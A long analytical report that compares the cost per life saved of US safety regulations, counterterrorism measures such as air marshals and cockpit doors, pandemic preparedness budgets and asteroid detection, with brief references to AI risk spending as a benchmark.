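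The estimated cost per life saved for the braking rule is probably too high because it leaves out injuries. The road-safety agency also expected the systems to prevent 24,000 injuries a year. If preventing an injury is worth about $15,000 on average, the benefit from fewer injuries alone would cover the rule's cost, leaving no net cost for the lives saved (own calculation).

The fine-particle standard costs less per life saved than almost any road rule, so environmental protection isn't inherently expensive. Particles affect tens of millions of people, whereas many of the carcinogens on the older lists affected a few factories. But the standard's cost per life is based on the highest forecast of deaths avoided, and would double if the true number were half as large. EPA now doubts the precision of such forecasts and has stopped putting a dollar value on these deaths.

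Congress had required the cameras, as it had the train controls, so their cost doesn't show what the agency would have chosen on its own. The victims were often small children whom a relative had backed over in a driveway, and many people think preventing such a death is worth more than the standard amount.

All the figures in this section are forecasts. Morrall and Heinzerling do agree that the forecasts are likely to be wrong in one way, because firms often find cheaper ways to comply than expected. A rule's actual cost per life saved may therefore be lower than forecast, if it saves as many lives as the agency predicted.

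### When a rule's cost may itself kill

People pay for safety rules through higher prices, lower wages or lower profits. This leaves them less to spend on medical care and other things that keep them alive, so at some cost per life saved, a rule should cause as many deaths as it prevents. *Death by Regulation* (Broughel and Viscusi, 2017) estimates that cutoff for the United States at $75.4 million to $123.2 million in 2015 dollars, or roughly $100 million to $163 million in 2024 dollars (own calculation).

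Their formula is simple:

> Cutoff = value of a statistical life ÷ share of each extra dollar of income that people spend on health

Suppose the VSL is $10 million and people spend ten cents of each extra dollar on health. A rule that costs them $100 million then lowers their health spending by $10 million. If they had been buying health care until saving one more expected life cost $10 million, the rule causes one expected death (own illustration).

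Other researchers have tried to measure the effect directly, by comparing the incomes and death rates of different people. Their cutoffs for the United States are much lower, between $8 million and $26 million (2015 dollars). Broughel and Viscusi think these cutoffs are too low, because part of the link between low income and early death comes from illness making people poorer. They also note that the cutoffs are close to the VSL, which would mean that people gain almost nothing by spending their own money on safety.

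The evidence that extra income prevents deaths is mixed. One study of Swedish lottery players found that winners were less likely to die, while a later one found no effect on adult mortality. A change in the law gave Americans born before 1917 larger Social Security payments than those born just after, and the group with larger payments died at higher rates. Broughel and Viscusi reply that income probably matters most in childhood and that its effects take decades to appear. That may be right, but their cutoff then rests mainly on theory. If the last dollars people spend on health care save fewer lives than the formula assumes, the true cutoff is higher.

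In 1992, OMB held up a workplace rule on air contaminants, arguing that its cost might cause more deaths than the rule prevented. Congress's auditors objected that OMB had treated a correlation between income and health as causal.

The cutoff is much easier to meet than the VSL. A rule that costs $50 million per life saved fails an ordinary cost-benefit test but still prevents more deaths than it causes. By Morrall's figures, four adopted rules exceed even the upper end of the cutoff: the limits on arsenic and coke-oven emissions, a 1986 limit on asbestos and the ban on DES. The train-control rule does too. At the midpoint of the cutoff, its cost would lead to about three deaths for each one it prevented (own calculations). The arsenic limit exceeds the cutoff only with discounting, because its undiscounted cost per life saved is far below it.

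### What range is fair?

A fair comparison has to exclude measures that no agency adopted and state the discount rate for deaths far in the future. On that basis, most adopted rules with a positive net cost fall between about $200,000 and $40 million per life saved, in 2024 US dollars (own calculation). Sixteen of the 26 adopted rules in Morrall's table are in that range even at his 10% discount rate, and most of the others move into it if future lives are not discounted. The median adopted rule in his table cost about $6 million per life saved in 2024 dollars, roughly half the official American values of a life.

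The cost per life saved varies too widely for any one rule to represent what governments pay. An AI safety programme costing $1 billion would have to save 5,000 expected lives to match a cost of $200,000 per life, but only 25 to match $40 million (own calculation). If it saved 33, it would cost about $30 million per life, similar to rear-view cameras and about 25 times as much as automatic emergency braking.

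## What has counterterrorism cost per life saved?

By one widely cited estimate, hardened cockpit doors cost the United States about $800,000 per life saved, and air marshals, the armed officers who travel undercover on passenger flights, cost $180 million per life saved. The estimate comes from Mark Stewart, an engineer at the University of Newcastle in Australia, and John Mueller, a political scientist at Ohio State University. It depends on how many people terrorists would have killed without each security measure. Nobody can observe that number, so analysts largely have to assume it, whereas road-safety analysts can start from the number of people who die in crashes each year.

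### Air marshals and cockpit doors

Stewart and Mueller, in *Assessing the Risks, Costs and Benefits of United States Aviation Security Measures* (2008), looked at measures meant to prevent a repeat of 11 September 2001, when hijackers crashed airliners into buildings and killed nearly 3,000 people. They divided each measure's yearly cost by the lives it saves, which they estimated like this:

> Lives saved a year = share of the risk removed × yearly deaths without the new security

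They assumed that without the new security there would be one attack as deadly as 9/11 every ten years, or 300 deaths a year. They chose ten years because they saw 1992 to 2001 as the period of heightened threat from al-Qaeda, the group behind the attacks. They thought this assumption favored the security measures, since hijackers had killed nobody in the United States in the years just before 2001.

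The shares of risk removed are also judgements. Stewart and Mueller assumed that intelligence, screening and other checks before boarding remove half the risk. They divided the other half equally among hardened doors, air marshals, and passengers and crew who fight back, which gives each 16.67%. But marshals can only stop a hijacking if they are on the plane. If they are on 10% of the flights that hijackers choose, their share falls to 1.67%.

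The doors cost about $40 million a year, including the extra fuel needed to carry them, and save an expected 50 lives. The marshals cost about $900 million, including the fares airlines lose on the marshals' free seats, and save five. The table shows how each measure's cost per life saved changes if the assumed number of deaths is ten times lower or higher.

| Attacks like 9/11 without the new security | Deaths a year | Cockpit doors, per life | Air marshals, per life |
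|---|---|---|---|
| One a century | 30 | $8 million | $1.8 billion |
| One a decade (Stewart and Mueller) | 300 | $800,000 | $180 million |
| One a year | 3,000 | $80,000 | $18 million |

*United States, roughly 2007 dollars. The first and last rows are own calculations. Multiply by 1.5 for 2024 dollars.*

Even with one such attack a year, the marshals would cost about $27 million per life in 2024 dollars, twice the US transport department's official value. With one a century, the doors would cost about $12 million per life, close to the official American values. Changing the shares of risk has less effect on these figures. In Stewart and Mueller's main alternative cases, the marshals cost between $90 million and $450 million per life and the doors between $400,000 and $2 million.

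The cost of the marshals later rose roughly in line with inflation. *Risk and economic assessment of U.S. aviation security for passenger-borne bomb attacks* (Stewart and Mueller, 2018) put it at $1,055 million for the 2016 budget year. With the other assumptions unchanged, that comes to $211 million per life saved, or $276 million in 2024 dollars, compared with $272 million for the original estimate (own calculation). *The TSA has a new program that could spy on you* (Mueller and Stewart, 2018) reported that marshals were on only about 5% of flights, which would double the cost per life saved.

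### The rise in homeland security spending

Federal spending on homeland security, which includes border control and the protection of infrastructure, rose from $20.1 billion in 2001 to a budgeted $58.3 billion in 2007. In *Assessing the Costs and Benefits of United States Homeland Security Spending* (2008), Stewart and Mueller put the increase at $32.1 billion a year after inflation and divided it by three estimates of the lives it saved.

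| Assumption | Lives saved a year | Cost per life, 2001 dollars | Cost per life, 2024 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending halves the 1970–2001 average of 104 deaths a year | 52 | $617 million | $1.1 billion |
| Spending prevents all 104 | 104 | $309 million | $547 million |
| Spending prevents one attack like 9/11 every six years | 500 | $64 million | $114 million |

*United States. The last column is an own calculation.*

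Stewart and Mueller's published range of $64 million to $600 million per life is based on these figures. The costs per life are about 10% too high (own calculation), because Stewart and Mueller adjusted the difference between the two budgets for inflation instead of adjusting each budget first. But they also left out spending by states and private firms, and the cost of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

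Some of the security may have caused deaths, because delays at airports lead some people to drive instead of taking short flights, and driving is more dangerous. Stewart and Mueller cite an estimate of up to 516 extra road deaths a year. If that is right, the security saves no lives on net, even under their most generous assumption about terrorism.

They argue that the money would have saved far more people elsewhere, for example through smoke alarms at $200,000 per life. But the estimate they cite, by Tengs and Graham, is per *year* of life. At about 17 discounted life-years per person, smoke alarms cost roughly $3.4 million per life (own calculation), which is still much less than $64 million.

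### How many attacks would security have to prevent?

In later work, Stewart and Mueller stopped assuming a number of attacks and calculated how many there would have to be for the spending to pay for itself. The method is useful for any threat whose probability is unknown, including an AI catastrophe. The formula is:

> Break-even attacks a year = yearly cost of the measure ÷ (loss per attack × share of the risk removed)

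Stewart and Mueller (2013), in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, applied it to hijackings that would each cause $50 billion in losses, including deaths, damage and economic disruption. By then they put the cost of the marshals at $1.2 billion a year and estimated that, with the other security already in place, marshals removed about 1% of the risk. The marshals would therefore break even if 2.4 such attacks a year would succeed without any security. Their best estimate before rounding was 0.6%, which raises the break-even point to four attacks a year (own calculation).

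Two cheaper measures did much better. One was a lightweight barrier that blocks the aisle while a pilot has the cockpit door open. Fitting it to every American airliner would cost $13.5 million a year and pay for itself if there were one attack every 200 years. The other was a programme that trains and arms volunteer pilots, which cost $22 million a year and would pay for itself if there were one attack every 50 years.

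*Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (Mueller and Stewart 2011) applies the same method to the whole increase in government security and intelligence spending since 2001, which it puts at $75 billion a year. It assumes that this extra spending removed 45% of the risk.

| Loss per attack | Attacks without the extra spending | Attacks the extra spending must stop |
|---|---|---|
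| $100 million, a high figure for a small bombing | 1,667 a year | 750 a year |
| $1 billion | 167 a year | 75 a year |
| $200 billion, like 9/11 | about 1 a year | 1 every 2.7 years |
| $5 trillion, a nuclear bomb in a dense city | 1 every 30 years | 1 every 67 years |

*United States, 2010 dollars. The last column is an own calculation.*

Mueller and Stewart say the spending would have to prevent all 1,667 small attacks a year. By their own formula, it would have to prevent only 45% of them, or 750 a year, which is still about two a day.

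The spending is easiest to justify for nuclear attacks, because even a fairly small chance of such a large loss would be enough. But this assumes that the 45% applies to nuclear attacks too. Stewart and Mueller argued in 2008 that efforts to stop a nuclear attack mostly consist of police work and control of nuclear materials abroad, which their homeland security figures leave out.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank where Mueller is a fellow, has published a version of the calculation that counts only deaths. At $15 million per life, the $978.5 billion that the federal government spent on homeland security from 2002 to 2017 would have had to save 65,233 people to break even. Terrorists killed 172 people in the United States over the same period. The calculation includes spending that would have happened without 9/11, so its break-even number is higher than it would be if it counted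 only the increase in spending.

### Deterred attacks leave no record

Defenders of the spending can reply that the 172 deaths show it worked. Nobody can count the hijackings that security deterred, only the plots that police uncovered. Air marshals had made 59 arrests by 2008, none of them for terrorism, which would be true whether marshals were useless or deterred every hijacker.

Deterrence is a particular problem for the $180 million figure. Stewart and Mueller cut the marshals' share of the risk to a tenth because marshals are on few flights, but a hijacker who doesn't know which flights they are on may avoid them all. To bring the cost down to $10 million per life, marshals would have to prevent 30% of the deaths that would occur without the new security. If they alone deterred every repeat of 9/11, they would cost $3 million per life (own calculation). It's hard to believe they do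 this much, given that hijackers also face locked doors and passengers who will fight.

Evidence from other times and places puts some limits on how many attacks security could have deterred. International terrorists killed nobody in the United States in the several years before 2001 either, when security was much lighter. In the years after 9/11, Islamist extremists killed some 200 to 300 people a year worldwide outside war zones, often in countries without America's expensive new measures. If the extra federal spending had saved 300 Americans a year, it would have cost $107 million per life in 2001 dollars (own calculation). This comparison can't rule out a rare, much larger attack, because a few years is too short a period to judge the risk of an event expected once in several decades.

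Deterrence also saves fewer lives than it seems to if attackers choose another target. Stewart and Mueller note in their 2018 study that terrorists' most sensible response to airline security would be to attack something else, and that they have an almost unlimited number of other places to kill people. A locked cockpit does more than divert attackers to another target, because it stops them from using an airliner as a weapon against a crowded building.

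### Losses other than deaths

The 2008 studies divide the full cost of security by the lives saved, without subtracting the economic losses that security prevents. Stewart and Mueller argued that this made little difference. They cited a report from RAND, a research institute, which put the economic losses at about the same value as the lives. The report also put the true cost of public spending at twice the amount spent, because taxes distort the economy. Correcting for both would therefore leave the cost per life saved roughly unchanged.

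The omission seems larger by their own 2013 figures. They valued the deaths on 9/11 at about $20 billion and put the total loss at up to $200 billion, so deaths made up as little as a tenth of it. With one such attack a decade, marshals would prevent about $300 million a year in losses other than deaths. Subtracting this from the marshals' cost lowers the cost per life saved from $180 million to $120 million. The doors would prevent about $3 billion a year in such losses, far more than they cost. With one attack a year, the marshals would also save lives at no net cost (this report's calculations, ignoring the small difference in price years and the cost of taxation).

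The political consequences of an attack could be larger still. The Cato analysis cites an estimate by the Stimson Center, another think tank, that emergency defence spending and overseas operations after 9/11 cost about $1.7 trillion. If another attack led to a response on that scale, marshals would prevent an expected $2.8 billion a year in such spending, about three times their cost (own calculation). Mueller and Stewart answer that governments can choose not to overreact, and that restraint is the cheapest counterterrorism measure. They are right about what a government should do, but an official who expects the next government to overreact has a reason to pay more for prevention.

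### Dread and aversion to risk

The public may also value preventing a death from terrorism more than preventing a death in a car crash. The Department of Homeland Security adopted such a premium. According to the Cato analysis, it first valued preventing a terrorism death at $6.5 million, then doubled that to $13 million. The marshals cost $180 million per life saved, which is still 14 times the higher value. To justify that cost, the public would have to value preventing these deaths at about 28 times the original figure (own calculation).

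One argument for a premium is that fear is itself a harm, so visible security could help by making people feel safer. This is a weak argument for air marshals, since passengers don't know they are there, but a better one for checkpoints and uniformed guards.

Risk aversion is another reason to pay more. Under the usual cost-benefit rule, a 1% chance of losing $50 billion counts the same as a certain loss of $500 million. A risk-averse person gives the large loss extra weight and will pay more than $500 million to avoid the gamble. Stewart and Mueller modeled this preference in *Aviation Security, Risk Assessment, and Risk Aversion for Public Decisionmaking* (2013), using computer simulations to account for uncertainty about the losses and how well each measure works. They found that a very risk-averse decision-maker was 48% likely to prefer keeping the marshals even if the chance of an attack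 was only 1% a year.

So keeping the marshals could be rational, but only for a government that is extremely risk-averse. Using the break-even study's figures, if the yearly chance of attack is 1%, the marshals' expected benefit is $5 million a year, against a cost of $1.2 billion (own calculation). A government that treated every danger this way would soon run out of money, and Stewart and Mueller say that few if any other government agencies are this risk-averse.

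### A valuation of life or a reaction to fear?

American officials mostly had no estimate of how many lives their spending would save, so we can't infer much about how they valued a life from their spending decisions. In 2006 a senior economist at the Department of Homeland Security said that "we really don't know a whole lot" about the costs and benefits of its work. Mueller and Stewart searched the department's publications and found only one numerical estimate of risk reduction. In a 2010 review, the National Research Council said that most of the department's risk analyses deserved "only low confidence".

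Early on, officials also believed the threat was much larger than it turned out to be. American intelligence agencies estimated that as many as 5,000 al-Qaeda operatives were in the country, and New York's mayor, Rudy Giuliani, later said that security experts had expected dozens of attacks. An official who expected an attack like 9/11 every year could reasonably have hired the marshals without putting an unusually high value on life.

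That explanation is weaker for later years. By 2005 the FBI and other agencies had found no true al-Qaeda sleeper cells in the United States, yet the marshals still cost more than $1 billion in 2016. When Stewart and Mueller assessed the secondary cockpit barriers in 2013, the government had not required airlines to fit them. On the 2008 assumption of 300 deaths a year, the barriers would have cost about $900,000 per life saved (own calculation). A government that valued a life at $180 million would have required them long before.

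Fear explains this pattern better than a high value of life does. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses "probability neglect" for the tendency to focus on a frightening outcome and ignore how unlikely it is. Probability neglect also fits the government's earlier response to the explosion of a TWA airliner in 1996. The government tightened airport security at a cost that the economist Robert Hahn put at $200 million to $300 million per life saved. Investigators later concluded that the explosion was probably not terrorism.

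## What did governments pay for pandemic preparedness before and after COVID-19?

Before COVID-19 reached the country, the US Congress agreed to give the main federal programmes for emergency vaccines, drugs and supplies about $2.3 billion for the 2020 budget year. For 2026 it gave them $3.2 billion. If these programmes prevent a tenth of expected American pandemic deaths, they cost $2 million to $3 million per life saved, much less than the official American values of a life. Nobody knows the true share, though, and if it is a hundredth, each life saved costs ten times as much.

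### The American budget

The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), part of the US health department, runs these programmes. Its Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) pays companies to take vaccines, drugs and tests through the late stages of development. Project BioShield buys the most promising products, and the Strategic National Stockpile stores supplies that states can request in an emergency. A separate fund covers pandemic influenza. The figures below come from ASPR's *Fiscal Year 2021 Budget-In-Brief*, operating plan (2026) and *FY 2027 President's Budget Request*.

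| Programme | 2020, enacted | 2026, enacted | 2027, requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARDA research | $562 million | $1,050 million | $654 million |
| Project BioShield | $735 million | $850 million | $725 million |
| Strategic National Stockpile | $705 million | $1,000 million | $938 million |
| Pandemic influenza | $256 million | $308 million | $308 million |
| Total | $2,258 million | $3,208 million | $2,626 million |

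*United States, budget years, at each year's prices. The 2020 and 2027 totals are own calculations. About $105 million of BARDA's 2027 cut only moves staff costs to another budget line.*

The total rose by 42% from 2020 to 2026. Consumer prices rose by 21% from 2020 to 2024 alone, so inflation accounts for at least half of the increase (own calculation).

Other agencies also fund medical countermeasures, the official term for these drugs, vaccines and supplies. Before COVID-19, ASPR projected total spending of $24.8 billion from 2017 to 2021, or about $5 billion a year. ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026) puts the 2025 figure at $6.7 billion, although that figure now also includes some disease-control programmes.

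In September 2021, the White House proposed spending about $65 billion on pandemic preparedness over seven to ten years. President Biden then requested $88.2 billion over five years in his 2023 budget, or $17.6 billion a year. Congress created a White House office for pandemic policy in its spending law for 2023, but regular appropriations never came near that annual amount.

By 2026 the Trump administration was seeking to cut preparedness spending. In August 2025 the health department cancelled 22 BARDA projects on mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million, saying that such vaccines protect poorly against respiratory infections. The administration asked for only $750 million for the stockpile for 2026. Congress gave it $1 billion in a spending law passed on 3 February 2026, four months into the budget year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Labor, Health and Human Services,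 and Education*. The administration's request for 2027 would cut the four programmes by 18% and abolish the main grants that prepare hospitals for disasters, while putting more money into making drugs in the United States.

In July 2026 the agencies said they needed $66.9 billion for 2025 to 2029, $33.5 billion more than they would get if funding stayed at the level the administration requested for 2026. The shortfall would be about $2 billion smaller if calculated from what Congress gave ASPR in 2026 (own calculation). ASPR also says that appropriations have "never been sufficient" to meet every requirement. The agencies' estimate is weak evidence of underspending, because they made it without regard to competing priorities.

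International funding fell short by even more. In 2021 a panel set up by the G20, a group of large economies, recommended at least $15 billion a year in extra international funding for pandemic preparedness. The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts, opened the following year and had raised about $2 billion by 2023.

### How many deaths could preparation prevent?

The economists Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023), in *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, estimated how often pandemics of each size should occur. They used a study of 476 epidemics since 1600, in which the ratio of small epidemics to large ones stays fairly stable over the centuries. They therefore estimated the likely severity of an epidemic from the full record, and the current frequency of epidemics from the last 20 years. Together these give about a 1% chance per year of a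 pandemic at least as deadly as COVID-19.

That 1% applies to a death rate close to COVID-19's official one. The paper also cites an estimate of 21.3 million excess deaths worldwide. For a pandemic of that size, the same formula gives about 0.5% a year (own calculation).

Large pandemics contribute most to the expected number of deaths, but data on them are the scarcest. Glennerster and colleagues assume that no pandemic can be worse than the highest estimate for the 1918 flu, which is 100 million deaths in a much smaller world population. They put the expected loss from all future pandemics at $712 billion a year worldwide (2021 dollars). Deaths account for $519 billion of this, valued globally at $1.3 million each, and the rest is lost output and schooling.

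The $519 billion is an average that includes future growth in incomes, and so in the value placed on a life. With growth of 1.6% a year and a discount rate of 4%, the loss in the first year is 60% of it:

> $519 billion × 0.6 ÷ $1.3 million ≈ 240,000 expected deaths a year

About 10,000 of these deaths would be in the United States if Americans died at the average global rate (own calculations). A simpler calculation gives a similar figure. COVID-19 killed at least 1.2 million Americans, so one such pandemic a century would kill an average of 12,000 a year. The 10,000 estimate falls to about 5,000 if pandemics are half as frequent, and rises to about 25,000 if the worst pandemic can be far deadlier than the 1918 flu.

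The cost per life saved then depends on how many of the 10,000 deaths the budget prevents.

| Share of expected deaths prevented | Lives saved a year | Cost per life, 2020 budget | Cost per life, 2026 budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | $23 million | $32 million |
| 5% | 500 | $4.5 million | $6.4 million |
| 10% | 1,000 | $2.3 million | $3.2 million |
| 30% | 3,000 | $750,000 | $1.1 million |

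*United States, at each year's prices. Own calculation. The shares are assumptions. Multiply the 2020 column by 1.2 for 2024 dollars.*

At the transport department's value of $14.2 million per life, the 2026 budget is worth its cost if it prevents a little over 2% of expected deaths (own calculation). That share is lower if preparation also prevents economic damage. If the United States bears these losses in proportion to its share of world output, it loses about $28 billion a year in output and schooling to pandemics. Preventing a tenth of that loss would offset most of the 2026 budget, leaving a net cost of about $400,000 per life saved (own calculations).

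The table also counts money as pandemic spending that mostly went on something else. *The Strategic National Stockpile* (Gottron and Wyatt, 2023) reports that smallpox and anthrax accounted for about three quarters of the stockpile's spending on supplies from 2015 to 2021, excluding COVID-19 money. Anthrax does not spread from person to person, so officials were preparing mainly for an attack. Excluding BioShield and three quarters of the stockpile's budget reduces the 2020 total to about $1 billion, or $1 million per life saved if the remaining spending prevented a tenth of expected deaths (own calculation).

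Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, think that governments could easily cut the yearly risk of a pandemic like COVID-19 by a fifth, from 1% to 0.8%. The programme they have in mind would cost about $30 billion a year and includes the whole $88.2 billion request and a national network that would look for new pathogens in wastewater. If it prevented 2,000 deaths a year, it would cost $15 million per life saved before any economic savings, and about $12 million after them (own calculations). The existing budget is only about a tenth as large, so we shouldn't assume that it achieves half as much, which would be a one-tenth cut in the risk.

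### Paying for vaccine factories in advance

During the COVID-19 pandemic, companies developed vaccines quickly but took much longer to make enough of them. About two years passed between the discovery of the virus and the production of enough vaccine for 70% of the world's population. Glennerster and colleagues propose that governments pay for extra production lines and supplies before a pandemic, and pay firms a yearly fee for agreeing to switch those lines to a new vaccine when one starts. Between pandemics, firms could rent the lines to make other vaccines.

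The programme would cost $60 billion at the start and $5 billion a year afterwards (worldwide, in 2021 dollars). It would provide enough vaccine for 70% of the world's population within six months, about seven months sooner than if governments waited. Its expected net cost is $35 billion in present value, because it earns rent and replaces some expensive building during a pandemic. The expected benefit is $539 billion, counting only the next serious pandemic.

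If about three quarters of that benefit comes from preventing deaths, the programme costs between $100,000 and $200,000 per life saved, with future lives discounted at 4% (own calculation). The net cost is lower. Glennerster and colleagues find that the programme would be worthwhile even if lives had no value, because the savings in output and schooling exceed its cost.

These results hold under large changes in the assumptions. Waiting becomes the better choice only if pandemics are 20 times rarer than estimated, or if vaccines reduce the remaining harm by 3% instead of 50%. Returns diminish as spending rises, as they did when regulators tightened the limits on acrylonitrile. Spending $30 billion at the start gains $303 billion over waiting. The next $30 billion adds $201 billion, and a further $53 billion adds $201 billion (own calculations from these results).

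A practical weakness is that governments would have to keep unused factories in working order for decades. During COVID-19, one American contractor with reserve capacity, Emergent BioSolutions, contaminated vaccine it was making for Johnson & Johnson. The economists suggest using the reserve lines to make other vaccines, which would show whether the lines still work.

Companies are unlikely to build this capacity on their own. COVID-19 vaccines sold for $6 to $40 a dose, but one study estimated that capacity for one more course a year was worth $5,800 to society in early 2021. Most of that value comes from delivering vaccines sooner, and firms earn little extra for doing so. When demand for COVID-19 vaccines fell, some firms began closing production lines.

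### What did the emergency response cost per life?

In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones uses the pandemic as a benchmark for spending on AI risk. He says that the United States "effectively 'spent'" about 4% of GDP, through reduced economic activity, to address a mortality risk of about 0.3%. At a GDP of $86,000 per person, 4% is $3,440 per person. If the response averted the whole risk, it cost $3,440 ÷ 0.003, or about $1.1 million per life saved.

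| Part of the 0.3% risk averted | Fall in each person's risk | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.3 pp | $1.1 million |
| Half | 0.15 pp | $2.3 million |
| A quarter | 0.075 pp | $4.6 million |
| A tenth | 0.03 pp | $11 million |
| A twentieth | 0.015 pp | $23 million |

*United States, 2024 dollars. Own calculation.*

The first row can't describe what happened. Jones puts American deaths at 1.3 million, about 0.4% of the population, so his 0.3% is roughly the risk that remained despite the response. The response saved the additional people who would have died without it, and nobody observed how many there were. If it saved as many people as died, it cost about $860,000 per life. To break even at $14.2 million per life, it had to save about 80,000 Americans (own calculations).

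The 4% may also be too low. Glennerster and colleagues cite an estimate that the pandemic's total cost, including effects lasting several years, was 14.4% of one year's world output. A loss of that size in the United States would raise the cost in the first row from $1.1 million to $4.1 million per life. Adding lost schooling in the same proportion as in their global figures would raise it to about $7 million (own calculations).

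A more basic objection is that lost output was not a payment a government chose to make. Jones himself writes that individuals limited their activity. Someone who stopped going to restaurants in March 2020 was mostly protecting themselves and their family, so the lost sales reflect private caution more than public policy. Some output would also have been lost under any policy, because workers fell ill and foreign customers stopped buying. The cost of the restrictions is only the difference between the actual loss and the loss that would have occurred without them.

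When officials decided on closures in early 2020, they did not know the price per life saved, because they had only rough estimates of how deadly the virus was and how well closures would work. Jones acknowledges that there is "little sense" that 4% of GDP was the right amount.

His better evidence for a high willingness to pay is a 2020 calculation with two other economists. They assumed a mortality rate of 0.44% and used standard values of life to estimate what Americans would give up to avoid the pandemic. They arrived at 28% of a year's GDP, or about $5.5 million per life at today's GDP (own calculation). But the calculation takes the value of life as an input, so it isn't independent evidence that people would pay that much.

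Even with these objections, the loss was much larger than spending on preparedness. In 2020, 4% of American GDP was about $850 billion, nearly 400 times the annual budget of the four preparedness programmes. If a pandemic like COVID-19 occurs once a century, a loss of that size averages $8.5 billion a year, still almost four times that budget (own calculations).

### Why did governments spend so little beforehand?

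One possible explanation is that governments place a low value on these lives, but the rejected spending is only weak evidence for this. If the $17.6 billion a year that President Biden requested would have prevented a fifth of expected American pandemic deaths, it would have cost about $6 million per life after economic savings, and rejecting it implies a value below the official one. If it would have prevented only a tenth, it would have cost about $15 million per life, and Congress could have rejected it while accepting the official value (own calculations).

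The vaccine programme is harder to explain this way. If Glennerster and her colleagues are right that its benefits to output and schooling alone would cover its cost, even a government that put no value on lives should want it.

Governments may also be waiting for one another to pay, since a country that builds vaccine capacity in advance leaves more vaccine for others during a pandemic. That may explain why small countries don't invest, but it is a weak reason for the United States not to. The same economists estimate that the United States would gain $61 billion, or $183 per person, by acting alone.

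The history is better explained by neglect of rare events. *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs* (Watson and Watson, 2017) describes how Presidents Bush and Obama both supported investment in health security after the terrorist attacks and anthrax letters of 2001. Interest then faded. *Public health prevention and emergency preparedness funding in the United States* (Sen-Crowe, McKenney and Elkbuli, 2020) found that federal funding for hospital preparedness fell consistently from 2003 to 2018, and that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's preparedness funding fell between 2011 and 2020. Budgets rose after COVID-19, but by 2026 the administration was proposing cuts.

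But officials kept buying protection against anthrax and smallpox attacks, which are rarer than pandemics. As with air marshals, they seem to have prepared for the kind of disaster that had frightened people most recently.

The most defensible reason for spending less is doubt about whether the programmes work, and there is some basis for it. The officials who advise on the stockpile's contents did not carry out the legally required annual reviews for 2017, 2018 and 2019. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness*, an audit for Congress, found that the stockpile often held less than the recommended quantities, although the health department had committed nearly $5 billion to it over seven years. Prashant Yadav of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, said the 2026 plan lacks a cohesive strategy and spreads responsibility across too many agencies, according to CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies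 say they need a big funding bump to prepare*.

These failures are a good reason to doubt that twice the budget would save twice as many lives. They don't justify much smaller budgets, because the 2026 programmes need to prevent only about one in 45 expected pandemic deaths to be worth their cost at the official American value of a life (own calculation). Some of the failures may also result from underfunding, since it takes money to stockpile the recommended quantities and replace what expires.

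## What does asteroid detection cost per expected life saved?

A new search for the dangerous asteroids that astronomers haven't found would cost about $1 million per expected life saved worldwide, or $26 million if only US residents count (own calculation, 2024 dollars, lives discounted at 3%). Both figures assume a 50% chance of deflecting an asteroid that the search finds on course for Earth. The first search, which looked for the largest asteroids, cost about $5,000 per expected life saved.

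### How many deaths should we expect?

Impacts have caused no significant loss of life in recorded history, so analysts have to calculate an average. For each size of asteroid, they use this formula and then add up the results:

> Expected deaths a year = impacts a year × deaths per impact × share of asteroids not yet found

The last term is there because once astronomers have found an asteroid and worked out its orbit, they can usually tell whether it will hit Earth in the next century. If it will miss, it no longer adds to the risk.

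NASA's *Study to Determine the Feasibility of Extending the Search for Near-Earth Objects* (2003) estimated the average yearly deaths from asteroids that had not yet been found. An asteroid between 1.4 and 1.8 kilometres across hits Earth about once every 3.3 million years. The study assumed that dust from the impact would disrupt the climate and kill 10% of the world's population, or about 600 million people at the time. That averages about 184 deaths a year. The study expected a quarter of these asteroids to be still undiscovered in 2008, so about 45 of those deaths a year would come from asteroids not yet found.

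NASA's team estimated about 300 "casualties" a year from asteroids of all sizes that would remain undiscovered in 2008. But over half of these were people living in areas that a tsunami would flood, and the team thought perhaps only 10% of them would die. Adding that 10% to the casualties from other causes gives about 155 deaths a year (own calculation), close to the 150 that Chapman (2004) and the charity evaluator GiveWell report.

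The US National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) lowered the estimate to 91 deaths a year. By then astronomers had found nearly 85% of asteroids over a kilometre across. The Council also used newer, lower estimates of the number of mid-sized asteroids and of deaths from tsunamis, though it warned that the tsunami revision might not be justified.

In a later study for NASA (*Update to Determine the Feasibility of Enhancing the Search and Characterization*), Stokes, Barbee and colleagues (2017) projected about 180 casualties a year for 2023.

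| Study | If nobody had searched | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| NASA, 2003 | about 1,100 | about 155 in 2008 |
| National Research Council, 2010 | more than 1,000 | 91 |
| Stokes and colleagues, 2017 | about 2,500 | about 180 in 2023 |

*Expected deaths a year, worldwide. The 2003 figures are own calculations that count 10% of tsunami casualties as deaths. The 2017 figures are for casualties, most of whom would die.*

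The estimate rose from 91 to 180 because Stokes and colleagues found that some fairly small asteroids carry enough energy to disrupt the global climate. They simulated nearly 60 million impacts with a wide range of speeds and densities.

All three estimates are uncertain, mainly because nobody knows how large an impact has to be to cause a worldwide famine. The 2003 study gave a range of 81 to 1,105 casualties a year, nearly a factor of four on either side of its central figure.

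The averages also cover many centuries in which asteroids kill nobody. Leaving out tsunamis and global disasters, NASA expected an impact that kills anyone about once in 1,500 years, and one that kills more than a million people about once in 70,000 years.

### What would the next search cost?

US law required NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across by 2020, as *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025) notes, but NASA missed that deadline. In 2017, Stokes and colleagues were planning a search that would start in 2023 and take 9 to 25 years. They estimated that it would cost $750 million to $2 billion (2017 dollars) and reduce the remaining risk from about 180 casualties a year to fewer than 80.

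One of the cheaper options was a half-metre infrared telescope about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth, at $766 million, or about $980 million in 2024 dollars (own calculation). NASA approved a telescope of this kind, NEO Surveyor, in 2022, committing to a cost of about $1.2 billion and a launch by June 2028.

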